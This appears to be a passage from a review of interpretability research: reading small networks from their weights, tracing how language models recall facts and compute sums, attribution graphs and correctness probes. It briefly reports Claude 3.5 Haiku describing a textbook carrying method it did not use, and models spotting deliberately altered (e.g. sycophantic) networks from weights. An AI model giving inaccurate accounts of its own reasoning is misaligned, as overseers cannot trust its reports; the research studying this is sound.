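
Six runs is a small sample, but the formulas also got worse in larger networks. When the planted relationship was an interaction between two values, Astra's formula accounted for about 85 percent of the variation in output in the smallest networks and 33 to 39 percent in networks with 3,457 weights.

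In the failed runs, Astra reported that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. It worked out the network's slope at one typical patient and extended that slope in a straight line to everyone else. The planted interaction shows why this fails. For laboratory values *a* and *b* between 0 and 10, it raises the risk only when both are high:

```
planted effect:          1.6 · s(a) · s(b)        s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

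straight line from a = b = 5:      0.4 + 0.4(a − 5) + 0.4(b − 5)
```

| *a* | *b* | Planted effect | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The line has exactly the right slope at the midpoint, but it leaves out the interaction between the two values, so raising either one from 2 to 8 adds 2.4 to the risk regardless of the other.

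Once Astra had a tool for running calculations, it recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, including those at two sizes left out of the table. It did just as well when it could use the tool to see only the network's predictions, not its weights. A correct description of what a network computes therefore doesn't prove that the model giving it has read the weights.

Other studies also report success on small networks. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) gave Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable a network of 253 weights that steers a tractor. Both models stated control rules that matched an exact calculation, although the prompt explained all the inputs. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested several language models on 42 tasks with networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. The best models could read small networks but could not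 yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

### Turning a network back into a program

The most complete readings so far are of networks that language models wrote. Astra wrote a network that plays Breakout by setting its weights directly, without training. Goworek and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, working separately, to translate the network into Python. The two models could use code to analyse the weights but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

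The programs also agreed on the method. Two units detect the ball's direction, and four more compute where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer then steers the paddle to that spot. The network ignores the bricks. This matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights.

Decompiled programs also explain mistakes. Claude and Astra translated three other written Breakout networks, two of which scored only 14 and 1, compared with about 500 for Astra's. The programs again matched the networks in every tested state, including their bad moves. Anyone with such a program can predict when the network will repeat a mistake and see which rule causes it.

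Part of the reason this works is that few of the weights do anything. In the Breakout network that Astra wrote for the MIT study, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are not zero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer are in use. The sizes of the weights help too. Suppose a unit passes its input through tanh, a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

```
written unit:   tanh(200 · x)                                  x = −1 or 1  →  −1 or 1
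trained unit:   tanh(0.08 · x₁ + 0.05 · x₂ − 0.11 · x₃ + …)    →  anything in between
```

The first unit computes a yes-or-no condition, which translates into an "if" statement, while the second depends slightly on all its inputs. A Breakout network trained in the usual way uses nearly all its weights, which have a median size of 0.08, so it contains no ready-made rules to recover.

Language models whose weights were written by another model look similar. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports rebuilding 21 of the small models that the MIT researchers had released for language tasks. In the rebuilt models, 99 percent of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The paper suggests that the writing model first works out a program and then expresses it in weights.

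How easily a network's answers can be explained from its weights depends more on how the weights are laid out than on whether a language model wrote them. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked three language models to build networks that answer multiple-choice science questions. When free to choose a design, all three built a table with one fact per row. One such network answers that hollow bones help a bird fly, and this answer comes from a row stating that hollow bones make birds light. Removing a single row changed only about one of the 3,530 test answers, so a wrong answer can be traced to the row behind it. When Claude wrote the same facts into a transformer, the effects of edits no longer reliably stayed local, which Ok and Lee attribute to overlap between the stored facts. Turner and colleagues measured the same kind of interference in a trained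 model.

Readable networks of this kind are also much less capable than trained ones. The best fact table got 54.4 percent of the science questions right, while Qwen3.5-0.8B, after ordinary training and some further training on such questions, got 82.1 percent. Goworek and colleagues found that the networks Astra wrote reached about 50 percent accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82 percent, and training the same network gives 97 percent.

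### Spotting an altered model without explaining it

Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of language models, some of which they had deliberately altered, and asked it to pick out the altered one without running any code. It often succeeded, though on some pairs it did no better than chance. It never described what the altered model would do differently. Its evidence was usually a side effect of the altered training, and in one experiment it mostly inferred the wrong behaviour from that side effect.

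Kundu's Claude runs did better than the original study at finding sycophantic models, choosing correctly from the weights six times out of six, but the question already named the behaviour. In another of Liu and Yang's experiments, Astra did identify an unknown fault. In all six runs, it found the group of patients whose risk a network underestimated. That network had only 209 weights, and Astra could use the calculator to test its guesses on simulated patients.

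### Models trained for the job

Astra and Claude are general-purpose models, but researchers have also trained models specifically to read other models' weights. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) describes the basic idea as learning a function from weights to interpretations. Much of the earlier work it reviews tried to recover only how a network was trained or how well it performed.

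Kabra and colleagues (2026) go further with Weight Oracles. According to Liu and Yang, they trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to diagnose properties of small transformers from raw weights, and used ordinary code for the steps that don't involve weights. Ahmed cites an accuracy of up to 99 percent on new cases when the language model simulates a small transformer. This shows that the model uses the weights, since it could hardly guess the outputs. But a simulation only reproduces the network's answer and doesn't explain it.

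Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) work with activations instead of weights. Their natural-language autoencoders convert a model's activations into text descriptions, then reconstruct the activations from that text. They learn to do this without examples of correct descriptions. This approach is better suited to explaining recurring answers in one respect, because activations come from a particular prompt, which can be one that the model keeps getting wrong. However, a description can help reconstruct an activation without correctly stating what caused the answer.

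## Intervention experiments on how facts are recalled

An activation can contain information about an answer without having caused it. To find out whether it caused the answer, researchers change the activation, let the rest of the network run as usual and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they take the new value from a run of the same model on a different input. Much of the early work with this method was about how models recall facts, mostly in models that are now several generations old.

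### Restoring one activation at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced facts through GPT-2 XL with a form of patching called causal tracing. It takes three kinds of run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
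3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activation at one token in one layer. The later layers then compute as normal.

The measure is the change in the answer's probability:

```
total effect     =  P_clean(Seattle)    − P_corrupted(Seattle)
indirect effect  =  P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)
```

For example, if the clean run gives "Seattle" a probability of 80 percent and the corrupted run gives it 10 percent, the total effect is 70 percentage points.

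| Activation restored | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, last token of "The Space Needle" | 45% | 35 points |
| Middle layer, "in" | 12% | 2 points |
| Last layer, "downtown" | 80% | 70 points |

The result in the last row is expected, because the model computes its logits from that activation. The first row is more interesting, because the restored activation is several words away from where the answer appears. The effects in such a table don't add up to the total, because neighbouring layers of the residual stream hold much of the same information.

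Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 factual statements and found a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues also restored early activations at the subject's last token while holding the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then lost its effect, whereas holding the attention outputs fixed made no comparable difference. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs look up properties of the subject at its last token and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

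However, an average over 1,000 statements may not describe any particular one. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the analysis and found that the pattern was less stable and that many individual facts didn't show it. Anyone investigating one recurring answer would therefore have to trace it separately. The formula works for any token, so this is possible for a wrong answer too. The main drawback is the amount of computation, which grows in proportion to the number of activations tested, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. A ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would need 480 restored runs to cover every layer and position.

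### From a name to its attribute

Causal tracing shows where restored information helps, but not how the information gets to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) by blocking attention. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". To stop the last position from attending to the subject, they set the relevant attention scores in several neighbouring layers at a time to minus infinity, which softmax turns into zero.

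Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 percent. From these and further experiments, Geva and colleagues proposed a three-step account of how the model recalls facts.

First, the early layers gather attributes at the last token of the subject. When the researchers multiplied the residual stream at that token by the unembedding matrix, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of a subject's top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. The share was 4 percent in GPT-2 XL when the researchers used the average of the name's embeddings instead. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP blocks at the subject's last token reduced the share by about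 88 percent, while switching off attention blocks in the same way reduced it by less than 30 percent.

Next, attention carries the relation to the last position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject. In 68 percent of the prompts, at least one attention layer's output to the last position ranked the eventual answer above every other token. The answer had ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's position, so the heads did more than copy the top candidate.

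Some of this extraction is visible in the weights. Geva and colleagues built the table of output-value products for each head, as in the toy example with Anna, Ben and Cara. For 30 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39 percent in GPT-J, at least one head's table had the answer among the ten strongest links for a token of the subject. The rest presumably depend on what the earlier layers add to the subject's name, which the tables leave out.

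### Adding up partial evidence

In nearly a third of the prompts, no attention layer ranked the answer first, yet the model still got it right. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, offer a likely reason. They studied Pythia-2.8B on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and split each head's effect on the logits by the token it had read from. They found four kinds of contribution:

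- Subject heads read the name and raise the logits of things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read "country of" and raise the logits of many countries, largely regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP blocks at the last position also raise the logits of many countries.

An answer can get the highest total score even if no single component scores it highest, as with the final "E" of ACETYLCHOLINE. Chughtai and colleagues give the toy example of a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtracts 1.5. The total is positive for 6 (0.5) but negative for 4 and 9 (−0.5 each), although neither test checks for divisibility by 6.

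The same can happen with the Colosseum. These logits are invented:

| Token | From subject heads | From relation heads and MLPs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Rome | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Spain | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

"Italy" ranks second in both columns but first overall, by 1.5 logits. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with one layer of attention and no MLP can recall facts in this way, with one head for the relation and one for the subject.

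The table also suggests how errors could arise. For a little-known arena in Italy, the subject heads might add only 0.3 to "Italy", bringing its total to 2.3, and the model would answer "Spain". It would probably give the same answer for other obscure buildings, because what the relation heads add hardly depends on the subject. If the subject heads added 4.5 to "Rome" for the Colosseum, the model would answer "Rome", which is the right city but not a country.

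Chughtai and colleagues found direct evidence of processes that could contribute to both errors. Subject heads "misfire", so one still strongly promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other countries and other facts about the subject often ranked high in the model's output. But the researchers kept only prompts where the right answer was among the top ten tokens, and it was usually first. Geva and colleagues also kept only correct predictions. These studies therefore show how a model could output a wrong attribute, without tracing a case in which it did. The dataset in *Summing Up The Facts* was also small and hand-written, and preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

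### Why a fact survives rewording, and when it doesn't

Attention in these models reaches only earlier positions, so the activations at "Colosseum" are identical in "The Colosseum is in the country of" and "The Colosseum can be found in the country of", which don't differ until after the name. Whatever the early MLPs add there is therefore available in both prompts. To give the same answer, the model only has to derive roughly the same relation from the remaining words, since a lead of 1.5 logits allows for some variation.

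This process works the same way whether or not the attribute is true. If training has left the early MLPs adding "Greece" at "Colosseum", the later heads can extract it under many wordings, just as they would extract "Italy". A wrong answer that persists when the question is reworded may therefore come from the attributes stored for the subject. If it appears under only one wording, the error more likely comes from how the model processes the relation.

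Recent measurements of how stable recall is are mixed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that 13 models were largely insensitive to how its factual questions were phrased. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B before and after rewording the prompt. Of all the components in either circuit, more than 45 percent were in both, although the connections between components changed more. Those prompts asked for ratings, so the overlap may be different for factual recall.

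*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted a fact from training and found that the phrasing of the question alone could change the probability of the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points.

A model may also store a fact without being able to retrieve it under an unfamiliar wording. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained models on invented facts. The 300 test facts appeared only as statements, while some of the other facts appeared in five forms that request an answer. The test used two further forms that were absent from training.

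| How the other facts appeared | Correct when asked as a list | Correct when asked as a statement ending in a colon |
|---|---|---|
| All as statements | 0% | 2% |
| 1% in request forms | 12% | 51% |
| 5% in request forms | 38% | 72% |
| 20% in request forms | 74% | 88% |
| 5% as reworded statements | 0.3% | 6% |

The requests in training were about other facts, so they can't have taught the model the test answers. They must have taught it how to use what it had learned from the statements. Rewording the statements helped very little. In terms of the three-step account, the model may already have had the attributes available at the subject but failed to extract them when given the new wording, although this table alone can't confirm that.

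Rare facts seem to have a similar problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes facts that a model has encoded from those it can also recall. In 10 of the 13 models tested, rare and popular facts differed much more in recall than in encoding. A model that repeatedly gets a rare fact wrong may therefore still have the right answer in its weights.

### Facts that work in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes, Berglund's team invented celebrities and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the team then gave a model the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one.

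The three-step account can explain this. Training on the sentence teaches the network to add the film at the tokens of "Daphne Barrington" and extract it from there, but not to add her name at the tokens of the film. Chughtai and colleagues also point out that modern models use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so the same name has different vectors as input and as output. They call their evidence for this explanation indirect.

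How a model is trained affects its accuracy on reversed tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that Llama scored 0 percent on one of these tasks, while GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80 percent. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) ruled out the possibility that models like Llama fail because they don't understand that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of". Its controlled experiment separated this possibility from the effect of word order. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly the same.

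In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, so that each fact appeared in both orders. This greatly improved reversed recall. However, in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models that had become better at reversal through other training methods and found little sign of a single shared record of each fact. Their measurements are consistent with two separate entries, one per direction. If so, a model could keep giving the wrong director for a film even though it correctly names the film when asked about the director, and correcting one entry might not correct the other.

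### A lookup that resisted explanation

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how neurons in early MLPs look up a subject's attributes, using a deliberately simple case. They gave Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

The researchers isolated the part of the model that looks up an athlete's sport. For athletes whose names have two tokens, the first two attention layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combination into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. The researchers could remove the other early components without much loss, and the five remaining MLP layers recalled the sport with 86 percent accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

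The next step was to explain those five layers. The input to the neurons that directly write "basketball" already distinguished Michael Jordan from combinations such as Keith Jordan, so earlier neurons had partly combined the two names. This contradicts the simplest explanation, in which the neurons that write "basketball" receive only the separate names and detect "Michael" together with "Jordan" themselves.

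Another idea was that the first few layers convert each name into an arbitrary code and later layers look up the sport for that code. The classifier couldn't use an arbitrary code to predict the sport of an athlete it hadn't seen. But its accuracy on such athletes rose steadily through the layers that were supposed to be producing the code. This ruled out a clean division into coding and lookup, though Nanda and colleagues think a weaker version of the idea may be partly true.

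After six or seven person-months of work, the researchers largely gave up on explaining the individual steps. They suspect there may be little to explain, because knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict George Brett's sport. In modular addition, a single method gives every answer, so training can find it and a researcher can recognise it. No such method gives each athlete's sport, so the network can store these facts in any dense arrangement that works. The researchers recommend treating these layers as a lookup table and studying how later layers use the result.

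This would limit what researchers can say about a recurring factual error. If a model always assigns an athlete the wrong sport, a researcher might show that MLP layers 2 to 6 produce the error and still find no faulty step, because the model's correct answers have no readable steps either. The result covers only three sports in one model, and 1,500 facts are few compared with roughly 50,000 neurons. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) have since taken the opposite approach and constructed MLPs that store chosen facts. They still describe how trained language models store facts as unclear.

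### What newer models confirm and revise

The broad account has held up fairly well. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe it as the canonical picture, with the refinement that the effects of several mechanisms add together. They trained linear classifiers on the outputs of attention heads just before the answer, in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers identified the correct relation out of five about 90 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to about 65 percent when they were given only the part of the outputs that came from the subject's last token, so much of the information about the relation comes from other words. These results show that the information is present in the heads' outputs, but not that the model uses it.

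The location of the lookup seems to vary more between models than the early work suggested. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models, using 100 correctly recalled facts for each. In GPT and Llama models, the effect peaked in early MLPs, as in the earlier work. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers had a larger effect than early MLPs.

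Their experiments gave conflicting results, however. In the Qwen-based models, restoring early attention helped a great deal, but replacing its output with the corrupted version after restoring the stream did little harm. Choe and colleagues think this second intervention failed to suppress attention properly, and a harsher one, which set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, supported their conclusion. Another possibility is that the information also reaches the answer by a different route.

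Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found such alternative routes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first find the earliest layer after which they can freeze the activations at her name and still get "German", which is layer 9 in their illustration. Then they test which of the layers up to that point are necessary by passing her embedding straight to a later layer and filling the skipped positions with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. A jump to layer 5 gives "English", so it skips something essential, but a jump to layer 4 still gives "German". From there they can jump to layer 8.

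For most of the facts they tested, the name had to pass through several layers, often with gaps between them, so no single layer held the fact. When the search could also use layers beyond the usual stopping point, it found at least one other sufficient set of layers for most facts, generally longer and deeper in the network. The model could therefore keep answering "German" after a researcher ablates a layer that normally helps produce that answer, so the unchanged answer does not show that the layer played no part in the original one.

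## Intervention experiments on how sums are computed

Sums are easier to study than facts because researchers can test every addition of two numbers below 100, and because a wrong sum is off by a definite amount, which can help researchers infer which step failed. Many models also represent any number up to a few hundred as a single token, so the whole answer depends on one set of logits.

### Neurons that cover part of the answer

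Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching with activations from an unrelated calculation, they found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network compute the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of these layers were enough for most of the model's performance.

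To find out what these neurons respond to, the researchers recorded each one's activation for every pair of numbers up to 300 and compared the results with a list of simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result lies between 150 and 180". If a rule covered 1,000 calculations, for example, they took the 1,000 on which the neuron was most active and counted a match when more than 60 percent of them fit the rule. By this test, 91 percent of the important neurons matched at least one rule. The threshold is lenient for broad rules, since a neuron with no pattern would score about 50 percent on "the first number is even".

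Here is an invented example of how such rules could combine to produce 158, the answer to 226 − 68. Each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number that satisfies it.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules, though each rule alone also allows other numbers. If the neurons for the third rule stayed off, 158 would tie with 168 and 178, and a small effect from elsewhere in the network would determine which one the model gave. The model could then be wrong by ten even though every active rule was correct.

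Two ablation experiments support this account. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on calculations covered by that rule fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95 percent, and fell less on other calculations. In the second, they chose neurons separately for each calculation, from all the rules that covered it. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off randomly chosen rule neurons did much less damage. The researchers conclude that the models combine many memorised partial rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than memorising individual sums or following a general algorithm.

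They also compared 50 calculations that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, contrary to their initial suspicion that too few rules covered these calculations. But the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker when the model failed. So the model seems to make its mistakes with the same kind of neurons that produce its correct answers. The comparison doesn't explain why the model gives a particular wrong answer, because they measured only the support for the right one.

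### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The small networks trained on modular addition place numbers on circles, and these language models do something similar. Their activations for a number *a* roughly fit the formula

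```
activation ≈ C · [ a,  cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)  for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ]
```

where C is a fitted matrix. The circle with T = 10 returns to its starting point every ten steps, so it represents the last digit. The plain *a* adds a straight line, and a circle drawn out along a line is a helix.

A good fit doesn't prove that the model uses the helix, so the researchers tested this by changing activations. In a sum such as 20 + 30, they replaced the activation at the first number with the formula's value for another number, such as 40, and measured how much the logit of the new answer, 70, rose. The table gives the average rise in GPT-J at the layer where each replacement worked best.

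| What replaced the activation | Rise in the new answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the new number | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix also has nine terms, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its better results. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no real effect. Removing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the activations altogether. On three of five other tasks, including integer division, the nine strongest directions did better than the helix, so the activations probably contain further information about numbers.

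In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLP blocks 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a version of the Clock method, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one.

### Why GPT-J is so often off by ten

GPT-J gets 19.5 percent of these sums wrong. When it gives a wrong number, the number is exactly ten too low in 45.7 percent of cases and exactly ten too high in 27.9 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers ten too low were not significantly more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, though a failure to carry would make them so.

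They think the trouble lies in how the model reads the answer off the helix. A simplified calculation illustrates the problem. It scores each candidate answer with four equally strong cosines, one for each circle:

| Answer is off by | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
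| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 |

An answer that is off by one gets a clearly lower logit than the correct answer, but only the largest circle distinguishes an answer that is off by ten. That circle can't separate answers 100 apart, so the model must use something else for those. GPT-J's actual logits are more complicated, but they most often repeat with a period of ten.

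The logits also tend to slope downwards, which favours smaller numbers. In the simplified version, a bias of 0.02 per unit would raise the answer that is ten too low to 4.01, just above the correct answer. This would make every sum wrong, whereas in GPT-J the correct answer's lead varies and only some sums fail. The same circles that give the model the right last digit also make errors of ten likely.

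### Whether the two accounts conflict

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and found that attention gathers the numbers and later MLP blocks do most of the computation. A neuron for "ends in 8" responds to a wave with a period of ten, and a neuron for even numbers responds to one with a period of two. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75 percent of its original performance. Many of the partial rules could therefore be the helix as it appears in individual neurons.

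The two groups mainly disagree about whether the neurons carry out a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as only part of the mechanism, and their evidence covers all four arithmetic operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses at once, and their evidence for it is weaker in Llama3.1-8B. Settling the question would require explaining how the model gets from the helices for the two numbers to the helix for their sum, a step that may well consist of partial rules.

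### Building an attribution graph

Both studies tested ideas that the researchers had in advance, a list of rules in one and a set of waves in the other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic that starts from a single prompt instead:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Like other transcoders, it imitates the MLP blocks with sparse features, but each feature can write to its own layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.
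2. They substitute the transcoder for the MLP blocks, which gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts.
3. For the prompt under study, they add a correction for everything the transcoder gets wrong and fix the attention patterns at their original values. This *local replacement model* gives exactly the original output, but only for that prompt.
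4. They draw a graph whose nodes are the tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. The strength of a connection is the activation of its source times its virtual weight.
5. They prune the nodes and connections with little influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. Then the researchers group similar features by hand.
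6. They test the graph on the original model by reversing the sign of a group of features and checking whether other features and the answer change as predicted.

Step 4 excludes virtual weights from inactive features, even large ones, from the graph. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the name to basketball and another from "sport" to sports in general. These paths are much like the subject heads and relation heads of Chughtai and colleagues.

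### 36 + 59 by two routes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds one for a sum near 92. Another path computes the last digit, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feeds one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, these two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.

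Interventions mostly support this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path broke down but the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

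The model also uses the feature for "6 plus 9" where nobody has asked for a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps predict the year 1995, since the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A fault in one such feature could therefore cause similar errors in very different texts.

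Suppose, purely hypothetically, that the size path of some model estimated 36 + 59 at 88 instead of 92, while the last-digit path still correctly gave 5:

| Size estimate | Distance to 85 | Distance to 95 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 7 | 3 | 95 |
| 88 | 3 | 7 | 85 |

An error of four in the estimate becomes an error of exactly ten in the answer. Choosing the nearest number is a simplification, because real features raise many logits by different amounts. The model would probably also answer 85 to 37 + 58, which should activate much the same size features. Correcting those features should restore 95, and changing the last-digit features should not. Only an intervention could show whether an answer of 85 comes from an error in the size path or from the model misreading the helix, as GPT-J may do.

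### What the model says it did

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked it how it got the result. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph for this conversation contained the same features for size and last digit as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned its own way of adding. A model asked why it keeps giving an answer may therefore describe a textbook method it didn't use.

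### Where the graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the published cases, which are successes, capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Someone investigating a particular recurring error has to study the prompts that produce it, and the method may not work on those.

The graphs also don't show why attention heads attend to particular tokens, because the method fixes the attention patterns. When the model had to give the opposite of "small", an essential step seemed to work by changing those patterns, so the graph left it out.

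The replacement model may also reach the same output through different steps. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the replacement model and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers. On a question about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all through Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it could hide the layer at which an answer goes wrong. Some of the intervention checks are also weaker than they look, because effects on features before a certain layer agree with the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answers.

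Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* repeats the method on a small case. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have published further replications and extensions. Free software now lets people trace circuits on a web page without writing code.

It is still unclear whether the method needs a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did better than strongly active neurons on all their measures. But Tigges and colleagues (2026) trace the causes and effects of the neurons themselves, which avoids the errors that a substitute for the MLP blocks introduces.

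## Comparing a model's internals when it is right and when it is wrong

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. Other researchers have made similar comparisons on thousands of questions, mostly trivia, looking for anything in the activations that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. An early study of this kind, Duan, Yang and Tam's *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024), reported that the activations of LLaMA models differ between genuine and made-up answers.

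The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For an activation vector *h*, it computes

```
score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))
```

where *w* and *b* belong to the probe, not to the model. Training adjusts them until right answers score near 1 and wrong ones near 0. If this works on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness. The rest of the network may still make no use of it. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely tends to accompany right answers, such as an easy question or a famous name.

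### The signal is strongest at the answer itself

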